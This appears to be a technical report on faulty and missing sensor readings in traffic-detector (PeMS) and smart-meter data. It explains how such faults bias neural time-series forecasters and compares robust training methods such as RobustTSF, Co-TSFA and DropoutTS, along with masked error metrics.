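A clerical error can also make a working detector appear to have failed. PeMS looks up each packet's identification number in a configuration table and discards the packet if the number isn't there. If the table lists a detector under the wrong number, PeMS discards its good data and reports a failure.

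Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, lists similar causes for electricity meters. According to its *Smart meter performance*, a meter may lose its connection to the supplier, lose it when the customer changes supplier, or never have joined the national communication system. In all these cases, the fault is in the transmission. The meter still records consumption accurately, and the customer can read the number off the display.

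Until someone reads the meter, the supplier has to estimate consumption. An estimate based on past use tends to follow an ordinary day or season, so it hides the unusual days that are difficult to forecast. In an archive without a mask or flag, the estimate looks like a measurement. Readings typed in by hand can also be wrong, and Wang and colleagues list data entry failures among the causes of bad meter data. If a customer types 12,845 instead of 12,485, the household seems to have used an extra 360 kilowatt-hours. If the correct reading the next month is 12,600, the calculated consumption is minus 245 kilowatt-hours.

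### How PeMS finds faulty detectors and fills their data

It is hard to tell from one 30-second sample whether a loop works, because a zero may be genuine. PeMS therefore looks at a whole day of samples, 2,880 if none are missing, and labels the detector good or bad for that entire day. The method that Bickel and colleagues describe starts with four scores:

1. the number of samples with zero occupancy, which is high for a detector that is stuck off;
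2. the number with positive occupancy but zero flow, a sign of hanging on;
3. the number with occupancy above 35%, a sign of being stuck on;
4. the entropy of the occupancy values, a measure of how varied they are.

PeMS calculates the entropy by multiplying the share p of samples at each occupancy value by the logarithm of p, adding up the results and reversing the sign. If all the samples have the same value, p = 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. Two values that occur equally often give 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a normal day with many different values gives a higher entropy.

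PeMS compares each score with a threshold chosen by experience and labels a detector bad if it fails any one test. Under the formula in *Measuring Traffic*, a detector fails when any score is above its threshold. This must be a mistake for entropy, since a stuck detector has low entropy.

Rajagopal and Varaiya describe a more detailed scheme, which PeMS runs at midnight. It has one state for good detectors and nine for failures:

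| State | What PeMS finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Line down | No data from any detector on the line | Broken communication line |
| Controller down | No data from any detector on the controller | No power or a broken link |
| No data | Nothing from this detector, though others on the controller report | Configuration error or bad wiring |
| Insufficient data | Too few samples to run the tests | Lost packets or a damaged controller |
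| Card off | Too many samples with zero occupancy (on ramps, zero flow) | Detector card off |
| High value | Too many samples with occupancy above 70% (on ramps, more than 20 vehicles in 30 seconds) | Stuck on |
| Intermittent | Too many samples with zero flow and positive occupancy | Hanging on |
| Constant | The same non-zero occupancy many times in a row | Stuck at one value |
| Feed unstable | Too little data from the whole feed, and the detector was already bad | Failed data feed |

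None of these states covers a clock error or a steady miscount, because a detector counts as "good" if its day of data looks plausible. Rajagopal and Varaiya point out that PeMS doesn't test whether the sensors are accurate, and they expect that such a test would make the network look significantly worse.

The daily check is also too coarse to catch brief faults. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that PeMS will never flag a moderate number of bad samples from an otherwise good detector. In their example of four neighbouring lanes, two loops went wrong for short periods. The faults were easy to see when they plotted the lanes against each other, but not from each lane alone. An older method from the University of Washington checks each sample separately by its combination of flow and occupancy. It can catch a brief impossible value but misses a detector stuck at a reasonable one.

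PeMS assesses a detector only after the day is over, so it labels live data using the previous day's result. If a loop breaks at 6 a.m., its readings can pass as good for the next 18 hours, which include both rush hours.

Once PeMS has labelled a detector bad, it estimates the missing flow or occupancy from the other lanes at the same location. It can't simply copy a neighbour, because in free-flowing traffic the inner lane often has a higher flow and a lower occupancy than the outer ones. For every pair of lanes, PeMS fits a straight line to past data:

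flow in the missing lane = a + b × flow in the neighbouring lane

Suppose lane 2 fails, and the lines fitted to lanes 1, 3 and 4 predict that it carried 101, 102 and 100 vehicles in a five-minute period. The mean is 101. If lane 4 has also just failed and reads zero, but still counts as good, its line predicts only the constant a, say 40 vehicles. The mean then drops to 81, while the median, the middle value, stays at 101. Bickel and colleagues prefer the median for this reason.

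The fitted lines depend on clean past data, and the method cannot fill the gap if the detectors in every lane at a location are down, as happens when a cabinet loses power. Even when the method works well, the filled values contain no new information about the missing lane. If a queue for an exit blocks only the outer lane and that lane's detector is broken, the filled data may show traffic moving normally.

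### How many fail in practice

Rajagopal and Varaiya report that only about 60% of California's detectors gave reliable data on a typical day in 2005. They also tracked three districts from January 2005 to March 2007. In that period, 24% of detectors in the San Francisco district and 16% in Los Angeles never worked. Most others failed and recovered repeatedly, often without a repair, which suggests that the communication network was at fault. No San Francisco detector worked throughout 2006, but 40% would have counted as working all year if "insufficient data" had not been classed as a detector fault.

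The share of road detectors in good condition varied widely between Caltrans districts in the second quarter of 2025, the latest period with official figures available by district. In Los Angeles and Ventura counties, 23.2% of loop detectors were good (Caltrans, *District 07 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025). In the San Francisco Bay Area, an average of 6,124 detectors were good and 5,495, or 47.3%, were out of operation (Caltrans, *District 04 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025). In San Diego, 57% were good (Caltrans, *District 11 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025).

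| District | Failed, October–December 2005 | Not operational, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 40% | 47.3% |
| Los Angeles and Ventura | 35% | 76.8% |
| San Diego | 5% | 43% |

The networks have grown and the tests may have changed in twenty years, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, San Diego's fall from 95% good to 57% is hard to explain by changed definitions alone. In the companion reports for the same quarter, the share in good condition was 96.1% in District 05 (Central Coast), 80.2% in District 03 (around Sacramento), 77.9% in District 06 (around Fresno), 73% in District 10 (around Stockton), 66% in District 12 (Orange County) and 50% in District 08 (east of Los Angeles).

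Three quarters of the loops in Los Angeles are out of operation, so a new dataset built from recent PeMS data there could consist mostly of imputed values unless its makers check the share of observed readings in each record.

Some smart electricity meters stop reporting. The UK energy department's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) counts 40 million smart gas and electricity meters in homes and small businesses. Of these, 92% were in "smart mode", meaning they communicate remotely with the customer's supplier. The other 3.1 million were in "traditional mode", the official term for smart meters that have "temporarily lost smart functionality" (*Q4 2025 Smart Meters Statistics Report*).

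The rate for electricity meters is lower than this headline figure. About 75% of homes have a smart electricity meter, and 3.8% of homes have one in traditional mode, so roughly one smart electricity meter in 20 is not reporting. pv magazine's *Stricter rules for energy retailers as UK smart meter deployment slows* (2026) cites government data for the end of 2025 that give almost the same rate, 1.1 million out of 21.8 million. For gas meters, the rate is about one in nine.

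The share of meters in smart mode also varies by supplier. In June 2026, it ranged from 89.2% at ScottishPower to 98.1% at E (Gas and Electricity), according to Ofgem. SSE's share fell from 94.0% to 88.0% in the second half of 2025 and then partly recovered. A forecaster that relies on one supplier's meters could lose a noticeable part of its input in a few months, even if electricity use did not change.

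Smart mode describes a meter's connection. A meter in smart mode can still drop occasional half-hourly readings, so its status doesn't show what share of them arrive. Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, reports that 36% of people with smart meters, or 6.7 million households, regularly send in readings by hand. Some may do it out of habit or distrust, but the figure is far above the official count of meters that don't report.

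### Random gaps and gaps with a reason

The damage a gap does depends on its cause. This report calls readings "missing at random" if the chance of losing one has nothing to do with its value, which statisticians call "missing completely at random". For example, a phone line might drop one packet in a hundred, however busy the road is. The remaining readings are a fair sample, so their average is still about right, but the forecasting model has less data to learn from.

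Readings can also be missing for a reason related to their value. Suppose a feeder supplies 50 houses that draw 90 kW in total at 19:00, and a power cut hits 20 of them. Those houses now draw nothing, their meters stop reporting because they have no power, and the true load falls to 54 kW. Multiplying the average of the 30 remaining readings by 50 would still give 90 kW. Filling in the missing readings with zero, usually a poor choice, would be correct here. If the same 20 meters had lost only their radio link, zero would be wrong and the scaled-up figure would be about right.

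Power cuts and lost packets leave identical gaps in a meter's data, but comparing meters can help tell them apart. If 20 meters on one branch of the cable stop reporting in the same minute, a power cut is a likely cause, while scattered single gaps suggest lost packets. Rajagopal and Varaiya made a similar comparison for road detectors by plotting the daily state of every detector, with time on the horizontal axis and detectors on the vertical axis. A long horizontal streak is one detector that stays out of service, and a vertical streak is a day when many stopped reporting together.

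Some data losses depend on a known feature of the sensor, such as its lane. On US-101 in the San Francisco district, more detectors had failed permanently in the outer lanes, where trucks tend to drive, and Rajagopal and Varaiya suspect that heavy traffic wears the loops out. An average over the surviving detectors would give too much weight to the faster inner lanes. Because the lane number is recorded, an analyst can correct for this by averaging each lane separately. Analysts have no such label for loads that went unrecorded in a power cut.

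Even packet loss may not be entirely random. Many detectors in the San Francisco district send their data over a mobile phone network. If that network loses more packets when thousands of drivers are stuck in a jam with their phones on, the gaps will cluster in the periods that a traffic forecasting model most needs to learn.

### What the network receives in place of a missing reading

A neural network needs a number in every cell of its input window, so something has to stand in for the missing reading. The three simplest substitute values are zero, the mean and the last reading. Suppose a sensor's training speeds have a mean of 60 miles an hour and a standard deviation of 12. The last reading was 54, and the next one, which got lost, would have been 48. Subtracting 60 and dividing by 12 gives the normalised values:

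| Value in the cell | Miles an hour | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| True reading | 48 | −1 |
| Raw zero | 0 | −5 |
| Training mean | 60 | 0 |
| Last reading | 54 | −0.5 |

When the data are standardized, the raw zero is five standard deviations below the mean, probably lower than the reading from any real jam on that road, while the mean becomes 0, an ordinary value. If a linear model gives the latest reading a weight of 0.4, the raw zero lowers the predicted speed by 0.4 × 48, or about 19 miles an hour, compared with the true reading. Substituting the mean raises the prediction by about 5 miles an hour, and substituting the last reading raises it by about 2.

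A missing value filled with zero before normalising becomes −5, while one filled with zero after normalising stays at 0, which is the same as filling with the mean. If a paper's only description is "filled missing values with zero", readers can't tell which method was used.

Raw zeros in the training data also change the scaling, as they did for the feeder. Suppose 8% of this sensor's readings are zeros that mark missing data, about the share in METR-LA. The mean falls to 55 and the standard deviation rises from 12 to 20. A zero then has a scaled value of only −2.8, so it stands out less, and a true reading of 48 moves from −1 to −0.4. Real differences between free and slow traffic become 40% smaller in the network's input.

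Filling a gap with the mean or the last reading can hide a jam. If a sensor stops reporting when traffic is moving at 54 miles an hour, and traffic slows to 18 over the next half hour, the true normalised speed falls to −3.5. Repeating the last reading keeps it at −0.5 for six steps, and using the mean keeps it at 0. Without a mask, the network can't tell these values from steady traffic. The mean for the same time of day would work better on a road that jams every morning, but it would miss an unusual jam or show a false one on a quiet holiday. Imputation models are designed to improve on these methods by learning from other readings.

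How extreme a zero looks depends on what the channel measures. Freeway speeds are rarely near zero, but household load often is. If a household's load has a mean of 0.5 kW and a standard deviation of 0.5 kW, a missing reading coded as zero becomes −1 after standardization, close to the value for an ordinary night when only the fridge is running.

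## What does a neural network learn from corrupted training data, and can training be made robust?

A faulty reading, like the missing 17:00 reading in the first section's feeder example, enters training both as a target and as an input. The network learns to predict a wrong value when the reading is a target, and to predict a correct value from a partly wrong record of the preceding hours when it is an input. Faulty targets are easier to analyse, because simple arithmetic shows how far they move the forecast.

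### How faulty targets shift the forecast

Suppose a feeder's true load on winter evenings is spread evenly between 80 and 120 kW and can't be predicted more precisely from the input window. The forecaster must therefore predict one value, q, for all these evenings. With correct targets, the best choice is 100 kW. Now suppose that 20% of the readings are missing and recorded as zero.

Training on squared error looks for the q with the smallest average of (q − y)², where y is the recorded target. The slope of that average is 2 × (q − mean of y), which is zero when q equals the mean. The forecast therefore moves to:

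0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 kW

This is the bottom of the true range, so the forecaster would underestimate the load on practically every evening.

Training on absolute error, |q − y|, leads to the median instead. Raising q slightly increases the error for every target below q and reduces it equally for every target above q. The total is smallest when half the targets lie on each side. The zeros supply 20% of the targets, so the true loads have to supply another 30%:

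0.2 + 0.8 × (q − 80) ÷ 40 = 0.5, so q = 95 kW

The same faults lower the forecast by 20 kW under squared error and by 5 kW under absolute error. The gap widens with the contamination rate, the share of readings that are corrupted, until the zeros become the majority:

| Targets recorded as zero | Best forecast under squared error (kW) | Best forecast under absolute error (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
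| 10% | 90 | 97.8 |
| 20% | 80 | 95 |
| 30% | 70 | 91.4 |
| 40% | 60 | 86.7 |
| 60% | 40 | 0 |

The size of a gross fault doesn't affect the median. If the faulty targets read 1,000 kW instead of zero, the mean would jump to 280 kW but the median only to 105 kW. If 20% of the targets read just 10 kW too high, the mean and the median both rise to 102 kW, so training with absolute error gives no protection against small faults like this, such as those from a loop detector that overcounts by a few percent.

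Absolute error also has a drawback on clean data when loads are skewed, because it trains the network to forecast the median. A household that draws 0.3 kW in 80% of hours and 2 kW in the rest, at unpredictable times, has a median load of 0.3 kW and a mean of 0.64 kW. The median forecasts for 50 such households add up to 15 kW, less than half of their average total load of 32 kW.

The relevant contamination rate is the rate among similar input windows, which can be much higher than the dataset average. If a mobile network loses 5% of a detector's packets overall but 60% during jams, most of the targets that follow a jammed window are substitute values, and so is their median.

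### The guarantee behind RobustTSF

Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *RobustTSF*, developed a general theory of training on faulty data and a method based on it. In their model, each reading z has a probability η of being replaced by a false value, independently of the others. They define three kinds of fault:

- constant: the false value is z + ε, with the same offset ε every time;
- missing: the false value is a fixed number ε, whatever z was;
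- Gaussian: the false value is z plus a random error from a bell curve centred on zero.

Their first theorem covers constant and missing faults in the targets, with clean inputs. Let L(true) be the loss, meaning the penalty that training minimises, when the forecast is compared with the true value, and L(false) the loss against the false one. The expected loss on the recorded data is:

(1 − η) × L(true) + η × L(false)

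Suppose that the two losses always add up to the same total C, whatever the forecast. Then L(false) equals C − L(true), and the expression becomes:

(1 − 2η) × L(true) + η × C

As long as η is below one half, the factor in front of L(true) is positive, so the forecaster that minimises the loss on the faulty data also minimises it on clean data.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that absolute error is robust to constant and missing faults and that squared error is not. Their proof relies on the forecast lying between the true value and the false one, so that its distances to the two add up to the distance between them. The formal result doesn't repeat this condition, which can fail. Suppose the forecast for a winter evening is 100 kW and the false value is zero. If the true load is 110 kW, the forecast's distances to the true and false values are 10 and 100, which add up to 110 as required. If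 the true load is 90 kW, the distances still add up to 110, but the true and false values are only 90 apart.

Half of the evenings have a true load below 100 kW and violate the condition, so the best forecast falls to 95 kW. If the inputs determined the load exactly, the median would stay correct at any contamination rate below 50%. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it becomes more accurate as the load becomes more predictable.

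Under a second theorem, squared and absolute error both tolerate Gaussian faults in the targets, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This requires plenty of data, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. For absolute error, it also requires the true loads to be roughly symmetric around their median, which household loads often aren't.

An experiment with faults only in the targets broadly supports the theory. Cheng and colleagues trained a small LSTM, with two recurrent layers of ten units each, to predict the next hour in the Electricity and Traffic datasets. With 20% missing faults on Traffic, the MAE on clean test data was 0.302 standard deviations of the data after training on squared error and 0.210 after training on absolute error. Without faults, both errors were about 0.195. With 20% Gaussian faults, they were close, at 0.214 and 0.206 respectively.

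### Faults at the end of the input window

To study faulty inputs, Cheng and colleagues kept the targets clean and placed the faults at the front, in the middle or at the back of the window. The table gives the MAE with 20% missing faults, after training on absolute error:

| Dataset | No faults | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.223 |
| Traffic | 0.194 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.251 |

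Faults in the most recent readings raised the error by 23% on Electricity and 29% on Traffic, while the same number of faults in earlier readings did little harm. On a dataset of daily exchange rates, where the forecast depends almost entirely on the latest value, recent faults raised the error far more, from 0.047 to 0.214.

The experiment's design accounts for part of this pattern. When a model predicts one hour ahead, the last reading is its most useful input. If the input window is the 16 hours used in the main one-step tests, it excludes the same hour on the previous day. A day-ahead load forecaster with a one-week window relies more on the values for the same hour yesterday and last week, so a fault at those points could be just as damaging.

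### Selecting examples to train on

Dropping every training example that contains a faulty reading can discard most of the data. If each example is a window of 16 readings and 10% of readings are faulty at random, only 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of the windows have no faulty readings. If 30% are faulty, the share is 0.3%.

RobustTSF gets round this by checking only the end of the window. It first fits a trend s to the whole recorded series z by minimising:

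sum of |z(t) − s(t)| + λ × sum of |s(t−1) − 2s(t) + s(t+1)|

The first part penalises the trend's distance from the readings, and the second penalises changes in its slope. Each example then gets an anomaly score, which is the distance between readings and trend, weighted towards the end of the window. In the main experiments, the last reading has all the weight. Examples that score below 0.3 standard deviations stay in the training set, and the rest are removed. The network trains on the remaining examples with absolute error, which limits the damage from faulty targets. Even with 30% of readings faulty, a perfect check would keep about 70% of the examples.

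With λ = 0.3, the filter can miss a fault that affects neighbouring readings. If a single reading lies a distance h above an otherwise straight stretch, a trend that ignores it adds h to the first part of the formula, while a trend that follows it adds 4 × 0.3 × h = 1.2h to the second part. The filter chooses the trend with the smaller total, so it ignores the faulty reading, which gets a high score. But if two neighbouring readings are both off by h, ignoring them adds 2h and following them still adds 1.2h. The trend therefore follows them, and the fault gets a low score. A detector that sticks for three hours could pass the check this way.

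An older approach corrects the suspicious readings and keeps the examples. Cheng and colleagues trace it to a 1994 paper by Connor, Martin and Atlas. The method trains a forecaster on the faulty data, replaces every reading too far from the forecaster's prediction with that prediction, then trains a new forecaster on the repaired series.

On the winter evenings, a forecaster trained on squared error predicts 80 kW. Suppose we replace each reading that differs from this prediction by more than a set threshold with the prediction itself. A threshold of 50 kW would change all the zeros to 80 and leave every true load alone. The mean of the repaired targets would be 96 kW, rising to 99.2 after a second round. A threshold of 30 kW would also replace all true loads above 110, and the mean would be only 89. The result depends heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold depends on the kind of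 fault. On the Electricity dataset, Cheng and colleagues found that 0.7 standard deviations worked best for Gaussian faults and 0.9 for missing readings.

Small-loss selection comes from research on mislabelled images. Networks tend to learn the regular examples first, so examples whose loss is still large after a few rounds of training are probably mislabelled. Cheng and colleagues tested a version that trains the network for three epochs (passes through the training data) and then keeps the examples with small and stable losses. The number kept matches the true share of sound readings, which an operator rarely knows. In forecasting, a large loss is weaker evidence of a wrong target, because it can also come from a faulty input or a real event such as a crash.

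### How much the methods helped

In the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues added faults to the training inputs and targets, kept the test data clean and predicted one hour ahead. Constant faults had an offset of half a standard deviation, and Gaussian faults had a standard deviation twice that of the data. The table shows the MAE with no added faults and with 30% of the training readings faulty. "Offline" is the repair method described above, and "online" is a version that fills in values as a recurrent network processes the series.

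| Training method | Electricity, clean | Constant | Missing | Gaussian | Traffic, clean | Constant | Missing | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.187 | 0.239 | 0.305 | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.233 | 0.446 | 0.292 |
| Absolute error | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.231 | 0.295 | 0.233 |
| Offline repair | 0.184 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.189 | 0.222 | 0.280 | 0.218 |
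| Online repair | 0.183 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| Small-loss selection | 0.180 | 0.209 | 0.214 | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.257 | 0.325 | 0.260 |
| RobustTSF | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.185 | 0.203 | 0.243 | 0.202 |

Missing-value faults raised forecast error the most. On the Traffic dataset, they more than doubled the error of models trained with squared error, from 0.196 to 0.446. Training with absolute error instead, which takes a one-line change in most software, lowered the error to 0.295, and RobustTSF lowered it further to 0.243. Small-loss selection had an error of 0.325, worse than absolute error alone.

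RobustTSF had the lowest error in every column except 30% missing faults on Traffic, where online repair had the lowest, at 0.233. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as better than all existing approaches. RobustTSF's lead over offline repair may also be slightly too large for missing faults, because the main comparison included thresholds only up to 0.8, but 0.9 worked best in the separate test on Electricity.

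Both parts of RobustTSF contribute to the result. On Traffic with 30% missing faults, training on absolute error alone gave an error of 0.295 and sample selection alone gave 0.310, compared with 0.243 for the combination. On Electricity with 30% constant faults, selecting the same share of examples at random gave an error of 0.222, compared with 0.183 for RobustTSF. The method also takes little computation. On a laptop, training took 37 seconds with RobustTSF, 27 with ordinary training and 68 with offline repair.

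The benefit extends to larger networks. On Electricity with 30% missing faults, RobustTSF lowered the error of two transformers, Informer (from 0.344 to 0.186) and Autoformer (from 0.341 to 0.289). But DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, had an error of 0.198 under the same faults without any special treatment, almost as low as the 0.194 of the LSTM trained with RobustTSF. DLinear did much worse with Gaussian faults (0.347 against 0.177) and on Traffic. An operator whose main problem is gaps filled with the mean might still try a linear model first.

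### What the experiments leave out

In these tests, a "missing" reading is a zero written into the file after normalisation, when zero equals the mean of the series. Squared-error training then pulls every forecast towards the mean. In the earlier feeder example, with a mean of 50 kW and a standard deviation of 20 kW, replacing 30% of the targets this way would lower the forecast for a 90 kW peak to 78 kW. A raw zero, as in METR-LA, is a much larger fault. Cheng and colleagues normalised the data before adding faults, so the faults could not distort the mean and standard deviation used for scaling. Faults already present in an archive can distort both.

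The errors in the table come from the best of 30 epochs, which Cheng and colleagues chose using the clean test set. Operators can't do this, and the same paper shows that a faulty validation set is an unreliable substitute. The errors after the last epoch are a fairer guide. On Traffic with 30% missing faults, they were 0.451 for training with squared error, 0.307 with absolute error and 0.250 with RobustTSF. The error for online repair rose to 0.285, which puts RobustTSF back in first place.

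Real faults tend to come in runs, but the main tests scatter them at random. In a further experiment on the Electricity dataset, each fault continued into the next hour with probability φ. At φ = 0.9, a fault lasts ten hours on average and about three quarters of all readings are faulty. Training with squared error gave an error of 0.479, compared with 0.206 for training with absolute error and 0.198 for RobustTSF.

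Such good results are possible with most targets wrong because the chance of a faulty target after a sound reading is still only 30%, and the clean test set contains only windows of sound readings. The network can learn a separate response for windows that end in a fault. RobustTSF's advantage over plain absolute error shrank from 0.022 at φ = 0.1 to 0.008 at φ = 0.9, as expected given that its filter misses runs of faults.

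The advantage also shrinks at longer horizons. With 30% missing faults on Electricity, RobustTSF improved on training with absolute error alone by 14% when predicting one hour ahead, but by only 4% when predicting 12 hours from a 12-hour window. RobustTSF also needs enough data, and it did slightly worse than absolute error alone when Cheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the training set, about a week of hourly readings.

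### Disturbances that last into the forecast period

RobustTSF keeps departures from the trend out of training. But some departures are real and continue, such as the extra load during a cold spell, and forecasts should reflect them. *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk, 2025) proposes Co-TSFA, which trains a network to distinguish these departures from those it should ignore.

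Co-TSFA adds artificial disturbances to copies of the training examples. Each disturbance rises quickly and then fades, a shape that Ekstrand and colleagues fitted to a real event in cash withdrawals. In some copies, the disturbance starts in the first half of the input window and the target stays unchanged, so the model should ignore it. In others, it starts near the end of the window and also changes the target, so the forecast should change too.

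An extra term in the loss compares how similar the original and the copy are in the network's internal representation (the numbers it computes from the window before making a forecast) with how similar their targets are, and penalises any difference. The representation should therefore change when the disturbance changes the target, and hardly change otherwise.

Ekstrand and colleagues compared Co-TSFA with RobustTSF on Traffic, using 16 hours of input to predict the next hour. These are the MAEs after training on clean data and testing on disturbed data:

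| Disturbance in the test data | RobustTSF | Co-TSFA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.155 |
| Continuous, input only | 0.514 | 0.186 |
| Continuous, input and target | 0.865 | 0.206 |
| 30% constant faults | 0.345 | 0.304 |
| 30% missing faults | 0.605 | 0.481 |
| 30% Gaussian faults | 0.787 | 1.065 |

Co-TSFA did better in every case except Gaussian faults. Its largest lead, 0.206 against 0.865, is for disturbances that continue into the target, but this result is weak evidence of how it handles broken sensors because the test counts the disturbed value as the correct answer. That makes sense if the load or traffic really changed, but if a meter is drifting, a low score means the forecaster has learned to predict the meter's wrong readings.

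The comparison favours Co-TSFA in two other ways. Unlike RobustTSF, it was trained on disturbances of the same shape as the continuous ones in the test. It also used TimesNet, a modern convolutional network, and was already 20% more accurate without any disturbance, so the choice of network may explain part of its lead.

A test on ETT data from electrical transformers shows the method's own effect more clearly, because it used the same network, iTransformer, with and without Co-TSFA. Over 15 runs, adding Co-TSFA reduced the MAE by 2% for disturbances that affected only the input (0.242 to 0.236) and by 9% for disturbances that also changed the target (0.323 to 0.293). On clean data, the MAE rose slightly, from 0.225 to 0.229.

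The ranking changes when the faults are in the training data and the test data are clean, which is the problem RobustTSF was built for. With 30% of the training readings faulty, Ekstrand and colleagues report these MAEs:

| Faults in the training data | Traffic, RobustTSF | Traffic, Co-TSFA | Electricity, RobustTSF | Electricity, Co-TSFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.203 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.218 |
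| Missing | 0.235 | 0.298 | 0.191 | 0.321 |
| Gaussian | 0.196 | 0.354 | 0.177 | 0.406 |

RobustTSF had the lower error in five of the six cases. The exception was constant faults on Traffic, where its error was still only 5% above its clean level, compared with 17% for Co-TSFA. Co-TSFA trains on squared error and keeps all its examples, so it is poorly protected against false targets. RobustTSF's errors on Traffic are very close to the 0.203, 0.243 and 0.202 in the original paper, so this is a useful replication by a separate group.

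Ekstrand and colleagues also put faults in both the training and test data, and the kind of fault in the test data mattered most. On Electricity, after training with 30% missing-data faults, RobustTSF's error was 2.11 on test data with continuous disturbances in inputs and targets, against 0.49 for Co-TSFA. With continuous disturbances in training and 30% Gaussian faults in the test data, RobustTSF did better, with an error of 0.81 against 0.95 for Co-TSFA. The paper emphasises that Co-TSFA often beats RobustTSF, a method designed for contaminated training data, but this is true mainly when the test data contain lasting disturbances, which RobustTSF is not meant to follow.

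Co-TSFA's artificial disturbances always fade. Ekstrand and colleagues note that permanent changes, such as a factory closing, would need a disturbance with a different shape. So would a meter that drifts until somebody replaces it.

### Limiting what the network can memorise

Dropping examples can also remove rare but real events. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this objection to RobustTSF in *DropoutTS* and propose keeping every example but having the network learn less from the noisy ones. Their method builds on dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal values at each training step, which makes individual examples harder to memorise. The share is normally the same for all examples, but DropoutTS sets it separately for each one.

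DropoutTS measures how noisy an input window is by removing any straight-line trend, splitting the rest into waves of different frequencies and rebuilding the window from the strong waves. The noise score is the average distance between the rebuilt window and the original. The idea is that regular patterns, such as the daily cycle, concentrate in a few strong frequencies, whereas noise spreads thinly over all of them. Within each batch of examples, the cleanest window gets a dropout rate of 5%, and noisier ones get up to 50%.

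This score works for spikes and jitter but not for some of the most common sensor faults. A stuck meter produces a flat line, which the method can rebuild perfectly, so the window would count as very clean. Removing the straight-line trend would also remove a steady drift. The score also doesn't depend on the target, so a clean window with a wrong target gets no extra dropout.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on artificial series with added random noise, spikes and missing values. They scored the forecasts against the original clean signal, which is possible only because they had generated it themselves. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SynTSBench*, use artificial series for a similar reason: when the formula behind the data is known, the best possible forecast can be calculated too. The next table shows how much DropoutTS reduced the MSE of six networks, on the artificial series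 and on Electricity without added faults:

| Network | Artificial series | Electricity | Electricity MSE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 46.0% | 68.0% | 1.528 → 0.489 |
| Crossformer | 11.4% | 0.9% | 0.213 → 0.211 |
| TimesNet | 3.6% | 1.5% | 0.206 → 0.203 |
| PatchTST | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.215 → 0.210 |
| iTransformer | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.215 → 0.214 |
| TimeMixer | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.212 → 0.212 |

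DropoutTS produces large gains only for Informer, the oldest of the six networks. The newer networks improve by 2.3% or less on Electricity. Even with DropoutTS, Informer's error on Electricity is more than twice that of any other network without it. Informer probably memorises too much of its training data, whether or not the readings are faulty.

One result seems to contradict the finding that faults in the training data raise the error. On the artificial series, the average MSE of the unmodified Informer fell from 0.966 at the lowest noise level to 0.828 at the highest, and Crossformer's fell from 0.450 to 0.409. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the networks from memorising. Scaling could be a simpler explanation. The strongest noise adds about 18% to the variance of the series. If the errors are measured in standard deviations of the noisy data, this alone would lower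 the MSE by about 15%, close to the 14% fall for Informer.

The paper's comparison with a selection method weakens its argument against dropping data. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) introduced Selective Learning, which leaves individual time steps out of the loss if they look anomalous or too uncertain to learn from. Zhong and colleagues applied both methods to Informer on weekly US flu records. Selective Learning cut the MSE by 19.6%, DropoutTS by 8.6% and the two together by 21.2%. Training took 44 seconds with Selective Learning and 17 with DropoutTS, because Selective Learning first has to train a helper model. The flu series has only 966 records, so the ranking may not hold for years of load or traffic data.

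## Can reported accuracy be trusted when the test data are faulty too?

In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues scored forecasts on test data without added faults. On an ordinary benchmark, the test targets come from the same meters and detectors as the training data, and nobody has the true values behind the faulty ones. If a share s of the targets is faulty, the published error is a mixture:

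reported MAE = (1 − s) × MAE on sound targets + s × MAE on faulty targets

Faulty targets can raise or lower the measured error. A missing reading recorded as zero is usually far from any sensible forecast, so it raises the error, while a frozen reading is easy to predict and lowers it.

### Missing readings and true zeros

About 8.1% of the speeds in METR-LA are zeros that stand for missing readings. Suppose the test set has the same share, and a forecaster has an MAE of 3.0 miles an hour on the real readings and predicts 60 on average where a reading is missing. Its MAE over all targets would be 0.919 × 3.0 + 0.081 × 60, or about 7.6. Most of that error would come from comparing reasonable forecasts with false zeros.

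Traffic researchers therefore commonly use a masked metric, which averages the error only over targets that count as observed. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, define it this way for BasicTS+, their software for comparing forecasters under the same conditions:

masked MAE = sum of |target − forecast| over the observed targets ÷ number of observed targets

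Papers differ in which readings they treat as observed. *STGAtt* (2025), which introduces a graph network for traffic flow, leaves out every target of zero. *ST-GFM* (2026), which introduces another graph network, keeps only readings above 1 in the original units. This rule removes speeds of up to 1 mile an hour on METR-LA and five-minute counts of 0 or 1 vehicle on PEMS04.

The rule can differ between two metrics for the same model. NERSC's *PEMSD4 AGCRN*, a settings file for the graph network AGCRN on PEMS04, sets no threshold for MAE but a threshold of zero for the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). MAPE divides each error by the target, so it can't include targets of zero. If any targets are zero, the two scores therefore cover different sets of targets.

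A paper's error formula may not show whether zeros are excluded. *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting* (2026) defines MAE as an average over all sensors and time steps, without a mask. *STGAtt* also gives a formula without a mask, but states in the text below it that zeros are excluded.

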